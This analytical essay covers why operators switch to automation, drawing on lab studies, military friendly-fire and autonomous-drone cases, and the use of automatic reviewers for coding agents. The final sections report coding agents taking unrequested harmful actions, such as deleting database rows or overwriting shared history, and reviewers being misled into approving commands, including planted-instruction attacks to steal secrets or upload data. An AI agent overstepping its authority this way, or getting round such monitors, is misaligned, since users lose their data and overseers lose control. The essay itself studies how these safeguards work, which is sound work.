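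*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust in the automatic controllers mattered mainly in relation to self-confidence. An operator who trusts a controller fairly well may still work by hand if they think they can do better. A statistical model using trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. Part of this close fit comes from the personal leanings. The pressure in these experiments came from faults rather than from a growing workload.

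In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley reviewed the early research and concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people turn automation on. They added that these factors interact, and that people differ so much that any one operator's choice is hard to predict. Later experiments have mostly supported their caution about prediction.

### Why a useful autopilot went unused

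Automation can save effort once it is running, but someone has to set it up, often when they have the least time. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied this problem in a helicopter simulation. Five people each flew a scout helicopter in 30-minute sessions while directing four other helicopters by typing commands. The scout's autopilot flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The designers expected people to fly by hand, switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type, and then take over again.

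None of the five did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times. Setting up the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most bouts of typing lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were urgent, and a player who delayed could lose one of the other helicopters for the rest of the session.

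Kirlik built a model to work out when switching would have been worthwhile. In the model, each second of flight on autopilot earns one point, and a 10-second typing session follows every 40 seconds without typing. A manual pilot earns nothing while typing, because the helicopter coasts to a stop. Someone who flies 40% better than the autopilot would earn 1.4 points a second for 40 seconds out of every 50, an average of about 1.1 points a second.

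If setup takes one second and there is no penalty for delays in typing, switching to autopilot for each typing session raises the average to about 1.3. If setup takes more than seven seconds, the pilot should always fly by hand. With a penalty of five points for each second of delay, switching is worthwhile only if setup takes a second or less.

So the people who ignored the designers' plan may have been behaving sensibly. But Kirlik fitted the model after seeing what they did, and couldn't measure the effect of a delay precisely. Five people are also too few to show how common each strategy would be. More generally, when switching takes a lot of time or effort, there is more reason to stay in whichever mode is already on, which isn't always manual control. An operator who expects a busy period may turn the automation on beforehand and leave it on, as two of the five more or less did.

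### Habit, noise and intermediate levels

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people ran a simulation of a complex workplace and could choose among as many as six levels of automation. About 95% had a clear favourite, which they used more than half the time. Participants strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most people rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved to a nearby one.

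If operators generally behave like this, offering an intermediate setting could matter a great deal. An operator who finds manual work too slow may choose that setting if it exists. If the system has only two modes, the operator has to choose between doing too much by hand and giving up nearly all control.

In one process-control simulation, people chose higher levels of automation when working in noise than in quiet, and this helped to protect their performance. The 60 participants trained for four hours and then worked for another four, partly in each condition. This is the most direct evidence here that a stressor can change the level people choose. But noise is a nuisance that interferes with thinking, and fear or a deadline might affect the choice differently.

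### Newer experiments on workload

Patton tested the effect of workload on a larger group. For the first experiment, Patton recruited 155 students to do two jobs on one screen. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching codes on packages. An aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" over a full truck, but it made mistakes on two out of 15 trucks, and the student still had to click. Patton made the work harder by using codes with similar-looking letters. After working both with and without the aid, students could choose whether to use it.

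The harder codes reduced correct matches from 93% to 81% and on-time dispatches from 63% to 57%. Yet about the same share of students turned on the aid at both levels of difficulty (60% and 55%), and students' confidence hardly changed. Students who never used the aid had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid. Students rated their confidence and trust after choosing whether to use the aid, so some may have come to trust it because they had used it.

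The pressure was also mild. On a five-point scale, students rated their workload at 3.33 with the easy codes and 3.55 with the hard ones. The extra difficulty was in the matching task, which the aid didn't help with directly, so some students may have seen no connection between the harder codes and using the aid.

Patton's second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty-one people recruited online had to spot a hostile ship among others on a screen, and could turn on a program that highlighted suspects. This time, use of the program differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels. But the program also became less accurate as the number of ships grew, from 89% with five ships to 62% with 20, so workload wasn't the only thing that changed. A third experiment changed how hard the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and found that perceived workload influenced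 use. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that people respond more to how overloaded they feel than to how badly they are doing.

A study of professional operators had a similar, though less certain, result. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four computer tasks at once. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance fell below a threshold.

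The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, and regardless of the order of the easy and hard periods. The researchers varied that order but not the overall load, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of load. The type of task mattered more. Without a prompt, aviators turned on the automation in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. Unlike in Patton's experiments, their stated trust in automation didn't predict what they did, though a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate effect.

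Felt workload did predict whether participants accepted a prompt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't. The researchers measured felt workload rather than assigning it, so something else, such as a task going badly, may explain part of the difference. The result is still relevant to any system that offers more automation while its user is struggling. For example, a programmer facing a long queue of Claude Code's approval prompts may be especially likely to switch to auto mode.

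More automation improved the aviators' scores but didn't make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. When aviators turned it on unprompted, they tended to leave it on longer than when they had accepted a suggestion.

### What pulls the choice each way

Dzindolet and colleagues combine several of these influences in one framework. Fatigue and additional tasks make manual work harder, so they should increase the use of automation. Switching modes takes effort, which discourages any change. People also compare the machine's reliability with their own, which they tend to overrate.

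Responsibility can make people reluctant to hand over a task. When Dzindolet and colleagues asked students why they had relied on their own answers, some said it was only fair to be judged on their own work. About 17% of those paired with a computer gave this kind of reason, compared with 44% of those paired with another person. The framework also predicts that heavy penalties for failure will make people work harder themselves and use automation less. Operators under pressure therefore have a reason to automate when they face too many decisions, but they may also have a reason to keep control when a mistake would be terrible.

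To see how these influences could interact, suppose an operator receives a batch of requests that all expire after 60 seconds. The operator takes 6 seconds to check each request by hand and gets 2% of these checks wrong. Automatic mode handles the whole batch at once but gets 10% wrong. Each wrong decision or expired request counts as one failure.

For a batch of *n* requests, automatic mode produces an average of 0.1*n* failures. Manual approval averages 0.02*n* failures for batches of up to 10 requests, the most the operator can check in a minute. Every request beyond the tenth expires, so larger batches produce 0.2 + (*n* − 10) failures. The last column of the table assumes that switching modes takes long enough for two urgent requests to expire.

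| Requests pending | Failures with manual approval | Failures if automatic mode is already on | Failures if the operator has to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

With no switching cost, automatic mode becomes the better choice at 11 requests. The switching cost raises that number to 13.

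Overconfidence can delay the change further. If switching itself had no drawback, an operator who believed that each check takes only 4 seconds would expect to manage 15 requests and wouldn't switch until there were 17. With 16 requests, this operator would expect 1.3 failures by hand but would actually have 6.2, compared with 1.6 in automatic mode. Fear of blame has a similar effect. An operator who judges their own speed accurately but considers a machine's mistake three times as bad as any other failure would switch at 15 requests.

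The example also suggests why an experiment might find no effect of workload. Manual approval is the better choice at both 5 and 10 requests, and automatic mode is better at both 20 and 30. A researcher who compared either pair could find that workload made no difference, even if every participant chose perfectly. To show a change, the experiment would need workloads on both sides of the point where the better choice changes, and that point differs from person to person.

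### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The students in these experiments risked little more than course credit or a few coupons, and most had only brief training. Experience may change how people use a setting. Patton describes an experiment in which people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners, partly because switching took them less mental effort. The aviators were experienced professionals, but a five-minute desktop trial can't reproduce the danger of a real flight. The finding that people compare the machine with themselves is therefore more likely to hold in real operations than any particular percentage.

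The automation in these experiments was also different. Patton's aids only gave advice, so their mistakes did no harm unless the participant acted on them. The autopilot and the pasteurisation controllers did act, but they replaced work that people would otherwise have done by hand. Someone supervising a coding agent or an air defence system in its more cautious mode is usually approving actions the machine has already worked out. That person can also save time without switching modes, by approving requests without looking at them. At 2 seconds a request, the operator in the example could approve 30 in a minute while the system stayed in manual mode.

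Switching is easier in some real systems than it was in Kirlik's simulation. A Claude Code user can change mode with a keystroke, so the effort should deter people less. The effects can also last longer than in the simulation, where a participant's choice ended with the session. An allow rule that a user saves when busy stays in force afterward.

The participants also made the choice themselves and mostly worked alone. In a military unit, a commander may order the switch to automation, and in a company, an administrator may make it for hundreds of people who never felt the pressure. Commanders and managers also have to consider what their rivals will do. None of these experiments included a human opponent who might automate first, so they can't show whether fear of falling behind would lead people to accept a mode they would otherwise refuse.

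## What combat shows about switching to autonomous modes

Combat involves the human opponents that laboratory experiments lack, but its records are much poorer. Among the best-known cases, only that of the Patriot crews in 1991 clearly shows soldiers raising a weapon's autonomy setting to meet a threat. In the others, an autonomous mode was already on, people kept the final decision, or the public evidence doesn't show which mode was in use.

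To prove that someone switched a weapon's mode under pressure, an investigator has to establish the mode beforehand, the mode when the weapon fired, who changed it and why. The investigator can get both modes from the weapon's log if it stores each change with a time. The reason has to come from orders, voice recordings or testimony, and witnesses who may be blamed aren't always reliable. Investigators can learn from wreckage what software a drone carried and whether it had a radio, but usually not what other settings its users considered. Militaries hold most of this evidence and publish little of it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, released only a short summary of its inquiry into Patriot, and the full report is classified.

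| Case | Public evidence about the setting | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, 1991 | An Army psychologist's account of the switch to automatic | Raised to meet a threat |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Inquiry summary that omits the engagement mode | Unknown |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The same psychologist's account of batteries in automatic mode | Already on |
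| USS Vincennes and an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The captain authorised the shot | Left to a person |
| USS Gettysburg and a US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Inquiry that blames the captain's decision | A person decided; mode unknown |
| USS Gravely's Phalanx gun, 2024 | Official confirmation that the gun fired | Unknown |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | UN experts and the manufacturer disagree | Unknown |
| Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wreckage with targeting code and no antenna | On at launch |
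| Altius drones | The maker's chief executive says operators approve each attack | Left low |

### How Patriot's automatic mode became routine

In 1991, ballistic missiles were too fast for Patriot's semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to the automatic mode that the Army had once told them to avoid. An operator who refused to switch would have had little chance of stopping a missile. The Army had been upgrading Patriot to counter such missiles since 1988, so the switch was not a panicked improvisation.

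The Army kept relying on automatic mode after the emergency had passed. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the 1991 war, but none led to a shootdown, and the apparent success against Scuds made the Army complacent. In 1992 Hawley urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with the mode, and "got nowhere". Over the following years the Army reduced operator training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

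Crews also lost the skills needed to supervise the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes crews moving "by degrees" from operating the system to supervising it, as each upgrade added more automation. By 2003 automatic operation had become normal, so no one had to switch to it in a crisis.

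### The two aircraft Patriot shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The programmed criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq actually had.

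The battery queried the Tornado electronically, but the aircraft's transponder didn't respond, probably because its power supply had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

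FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". The Ministry of Defence uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to its battalion headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The ministry says the crew made the decision and launched, but doesn't give the engagement mode.

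Other evidence about the battery's mode is mixed. If the crew had to decide to fire, the battery was probably in semi-automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". Both could be true if the battery had set automatic fire only for ballistic missiles. The inquiries also disagree on how long the crew had, which the British board put at about a minute and Hawley at less than 10 seconds.

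After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

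The official summary, by contrast, suggests that headquarters meant to fire. As quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it says the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to launch status. In neither version did anyone raise the engagement mode that night. The system was already set to fire by itself, and only the standby order held it back until one spoken command lifted that order.

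An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that US Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

Patriot also did the job the Army had put it in automatic mode to do. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, and judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But two of the 11 engagements by US units destroyed friendly aircraft. The board thought a largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this war had nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many more flights than missiles,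 even a very small chance of misidentifying each aircraft could lead to disaster.

### What changed afterwards

The F/A-18's loss led the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, to bar the system from firing, even in self-defence, unless a controller specifically approved the shot. Hawley points out that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

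The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. The Army added more oversight of firing decisions, taught crews to question the computer's classifications and tried a larger command team at battalion level. But in an operational test of the new software and command team, Hawley still saw friendly aircraft mistakenly engaged far too often.

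So commanders can restrict a system's autonomy after an accident, just as they can expand it in response to a threat. In 2003 they restricted first the launchers and then the authority to fire, but left the automatic mode unchanged, so an observer who tracked only the mode switch would have missed both changes.

### When a person gives the order

Leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee a better one. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, not the ship's Aegis combat system, authorised the shot. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the data Aegis recorded showed it climbing.

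On the Vincennes, people under stress misreported correct data, so more automation might have helped, at least with reading the aircraft's altitude. Patriot crews in Kuwait and Iraq instead accepted a computer's wrong classification, and less trust in automation might have saved the Tornado. Hawley lists the Vincennes among several well-publicised warnings that never appeared in the Army's human-factors reviews of Patriot.

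Another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea in December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired both missiles within about a minute and also targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it.

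The Navy's inquiry found that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to the captain, who had lost track of the situation. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the contributing conditions. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, the data link was unreliable, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

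A captain who decides to shoot is evidently not leaving the whole engagement to the computer. But neither account gives the Aegis settings, so they don't show how much the system had done before the captain decided, or whether the crew had raised its autonomy during the attack.

### Missing modes in the Red Sea and the Iran war

Automatic fire seems likely in another Red Sea case. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, calls Phalanx automated, but the gun also has a manual mode, so this description doesn't show which mode the crew used. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) wouldn't explain why the crew had used the gun when the ship had longer-range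 weapons.

A crew facing a missile seconds from impact would have had good reason to be in automatic mode already, because switching at that point would use up much of the time that automation is supposed to save. Where the case for automatic fire is strongest, operators may therefore choose it hours earlier, as a precaution.

The best-known friendly-fire incident of the 2026 Iran war may not have involved an air defence system's mode. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggested a ground-based missile system.

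Later reports blamed a fighter pilot. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes a Kuwaiti jet that was responding to Iranian drones, and EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that one pilot launched three missiles. The US military hadn't confirmed this when the reports appeared. If they are right, the incident shows how easily people misidentify aircraft in a crowded sky, but it isn't evidence about whether crews switch to automatic.

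### Why jamming favours autonomy in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to an operator, who flies the drone, finds the target and decides to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link the "tether" and treats it as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed weapons. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, many drones crash or drift away. Relying on the link also takes a lot of people, typically three to six for a strike with a single drone.

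Jamming can make software the better choice even when a pilot with a working link hits the target more often. Suppose a pilot hits the target on 60% of flights when the link holds, and software flying alone hits it on 30%. If jammers cut the link on half of all flights, the pilot's success rate also falls to 30%. If they cut it on more than half, the software does better.

The answer also depends on how much weight a commander gives to wrong strikes. Suppose the software hits the wrong thing on another 10% of flights, the pilot never does, and the commander counts each wrong strike as cancelling out one good one. The software's score then falls to 20%, and the pilot remains the better choice until jammers cut two-thirds of the links. A commander who ignores wrong strikes would switch to the software at a much lower level of jamming.

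An operator can choose targets while the link still works, so jamming doesn't force an army to let software choose them. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Having the operator choose first protects against a link that fails near the end of a flight, but it helps less when jamming covers the whole route. Software that can search for a target is most attractive in that case.

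### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia has gone furthest toward full autonomy with the V2U, an attack drone it deployed in February 2025. Just Security reports that the drone can find, select and attack a target without an operator, but analysts disagree about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", then later in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

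Part of the disagreement is about definitions. CSIS's stricter standard requires a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find the target and choose how to strike it. A drone that follows a preplanned route and then picks its own target would not meet this standard but would still be an autonomous weapon under US policy.

The most detailed evidence comes from a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, investigators found small Nvidia computers but no radio antennas in the wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city. Their memory was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the terrain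 images used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack.

Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station. Ukrainian officials and the forensic team concluded that its software chose the exact target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded beside people sheltering there.

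This is much stronger evidence than a computer chip alone, which might only have helped the drone navigate. The missing antenna means an operator couldn't have approved the attack by radio after launch. But the investigators belong to one side in the war, and outsiders can't inspect the code. The deaths also resulted from a crash, so they don't show that the software selected people as targets.

The software's role in selecting the target is also open to dispute. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to hunt particular objects. If the operators had already selected the petrol station as the target, the software may only have selected which part to hit, which could make the drone semi-autonomous under US policy. If they had given the drone only a place to search, it would count as autonomous.

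Neither reading involves a crew raising the autonomy setting during a battle. The Molniya had no antenna, so an operator couldn't switch it to a more cautious mode in flight. Someone had chosen to fly it that way before launch, apparently as part of a test programme. Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May, after several months of testing self-targeting on the V2U. On some of those V2U flights, a person picked the objective and the software handled only the final approach. Russia has therefore used the V2U with different amounts of autonomy, but the reports don't show whether operators changed a setting or engineers installed different software.

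### The disputed attack in Libya

The evidence from Libya is thinner. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters in March 2020. The panel described weapons that needed no data link between operator and munition, which led some analysts to conclude that the Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets. STM, the manufacturer, denies this.

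Even if a weapon had no data link when it struck, an operator could have selected a vehicle on a screen earlier and let the weapon finish the attack after losing the signal. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* notes how hard it is to prove that no person was involved at some point. A mission log or the operator's testimony could show who selected the target. Recovered software could show what the Kargu-2 was able to do, but not which of its advertised modes someone used that day.

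### Buyers who want a person involved

Some buyers want less autonomy than a weapon can offer. Fortem Technologies, a US company, makes the DroneHunter, a drone that catches other drones in a net. Its co-founder Adam Robertson told Undark that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". Those customers mostly want protection from drones, so his remark isn't evidence of what armies buying attack weapons want. The human role is also small. In a 2021 demonstration, a person authorised the hunt, and the DroneHunter then took off, chased its target and fired the net by itself.

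Buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, reportedly asked its maker for safeguards against automatic firing, though this rests on a seller's account. The Altius drone is better evidence of restraint in the field, because its operators reportedly approve each attack even though it could complete the mission alone. Just Security interprets US policy as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report that the military has fielded one. The Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

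These choices may not last if rivals make different ones. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. It recommends that US forces start experimenting in training exercises, so they can learn without first using the weapons in combat. This is a think tank's advice, and doesn't show that any commander has acted on it.

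### Will militaries eventually use a latent capability?

In their essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Watts predict that without binding rules, armies that have even a latent capability for autonomous attack "may, eventually, come to use it". Patriot's automatic mode fits this prediction well, since crews began using it in combat seven years after the Army fielded it. But the example is imperfect because Patriot had been upgraded in between, and the 1984 version couldn't engage ballistic missiles. Patriot also defends against incoming threats, whereas Bode and Watts are concerned with loitering munitions that search for targets.

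Russia's drones support the broader claim that armies under pressure will adopt autonomous targeting. They don't yet support the narrower claim about latent capability, because Russia appears to have developed and tested new software rather than switched on something already installed. The Kargu-2 would be the closest match if anyone could prove what happened in Libya. The Altius counts against the prediction for now, but no period of restraint can refute a prediction that something will happen "eventually".

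The available cases are also a biased sample. A shootdown of a friendly aircraft leads to an inquiry, and a drone that kills civilians leaves wreckage. The public rarely hears about it when a crew uses automatic mode successfully, or considers using it and decides not to. Counting known cases would therefore exaggerate how often autonomous modes go wrong, and it wouldn't show how often crews choose them.

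A fairer test would specify a weapon that already has the capability and a period, such as five years of combat use, then check whether orders or settings change without new targeting software. If an Altius user lost many links to jamming and responded by no longer requiring approval for each attack, that would clearly confirm Bode and Watts's prediction. If users kept approving each attack through five years of heavy jamming, the prediction would look much weaker, at least for that weapon.

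## What happens when autonomy is turned up

In an experiment Anthropic ran before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The experiment tested the usual reason for keeping an agent's autonomy low, which is that a person who has to approve each action will stop the dangerous ones. The result provides little evidence about people who check carefully, and it doesn't apply to bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

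### The same commands shown to people and to the reviewer

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

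The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
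| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring their approval for everything the reviewer let through would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits older research, cited by Wu and colleagues, showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Manual approval therefore seems to protect least in long sessions, when the agent has had the most chances to do something wrong.

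### How many more dangerous commands would cancel the advantage

A better reviewer wouldn't help if auto mode also led the agent to attempt many more dangerous commands. In the experiment, people let through 910 of 1,053 commands (86.4%) and the reviewer let through 116 (11.0%). If an agent attempts *d* dangerous commands under manual approval and *k* times as many in auto mode, 0.864*d* get through under manual approval and 0.110*kd* in auto mode. Auto mode lets through fewer as long as *k* is below 0.864 ÷ 0.110, or about 7.8.

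*k* is probably above 1, because in auto mode the agent works for longer and asks fewer clarifying questions. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If dangerous attempts grew in proportion, *k* would be 1.25. An agent that asks fewer questions might also guess wrongly more often, which would push *k* higher. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement, but *k* would have to rise far above 1.25 to reach 7.8.

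The break-even point depends heavily on how careful the person is. The last column uses a higher miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic found in an earlier test of the reviewer.

| Share of dangerous commands the person blocks | Break-even *k* if the reviewer misses 11% | Break-even *k* if the reviewer misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.8 | 5.1 |
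| 17% (testers early in a session) | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Someone who blocks 95% of dangerous commands is safer with manual approval, even if auto mode adds no new danger. For someone who blocks half of them, auto mode is safer unless it roughly triples or quadruples the danger.

### Doubts about the experiment

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose live database is at stake has more reason to read a prompt and is more likely to recognise what a command would destroy. But to match the reviewer, real users would have to catch about six and a half times as large a share as the testers did. Some might, but it's hard to believe most would, given how routinely Claude Code users approve prompts.

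The commands may also have been easy for the reviewer to catch. They were clearly dangerous, and since the study inserted them at a set point, the tester probably hadn't requested anything like them. The reviewer has more trouble when a user has asked for something similar. In Anthropic's earlier test, which used 52 real cases of Claude overreaching while working for Anthropic employees, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

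The earlier test had 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%, which is consistent with the later 11%. The test also can't show how people would have done on the same cases, since Anthropic collected some of them because an employee had refused the action.

Part of the 17% miss rate came from a deliberate choice to reduce false alarms. The reviewer's quick first pass alone missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second pass raised the miss rate to 17% but cut false alarms to 0.4%, which is 40 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850. A company that cared more about protecting its servers than avoiding interruptions might reasonably prefer the first pass alone.

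Anthropic ran the comparison and used it to justify a change it wanted to make, so an independent repeat would be valuable. It has been fairly frank about the limits, though, writing in the earlier report that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated 7 out of 10 or higher for severity, a range that includes deleting rows from a live database. The rate for auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower at every other severity level Anthropic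 tested.

These people were doing their own work, which answers the main complaint about the experiment. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flag sessions in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would be worse overall, despite its lower percentage, whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

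Users also chose their own modes in those months. Anthropic had told people to use manual review for sensitive infrastructure, so manual sessions may have involved more live databases. Some of the harm in those sessions may also have come from commands that no person saw, because a broad allow rule in Manual mode approves commands that the reviewer would check in auto mode. Such harm would be evidence against Manual mode as people use it, but not against human judgement.

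The experiment and the session data have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. Together, they make it likely that automatic review is safer than manual approval for a typical Claude Code user, though it's still unclear whether that holds for a careful user.

### What automatic reviewers miss

Other companies' results are similar where they exist. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex on invented cases of an agent overreaching, and it denied 90.3% of them. When planted instructions prompted the agent to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, the reviewer denied 99.3% of the actions. It denied 90.2% across all types of planted-instruction attack, including deletions, though OpenAI considers most of the additional actions it allowed too minor to block. OpenAI's staff and automated attackers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving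 commands.

OpenAI's illustration of its internal use shows the benefit to the user. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use and on invented dangerous cases, but give no miss rate. The block rate alone can't show how well the reviewer works, because blocking 4% of actions at random would produce the same rate.

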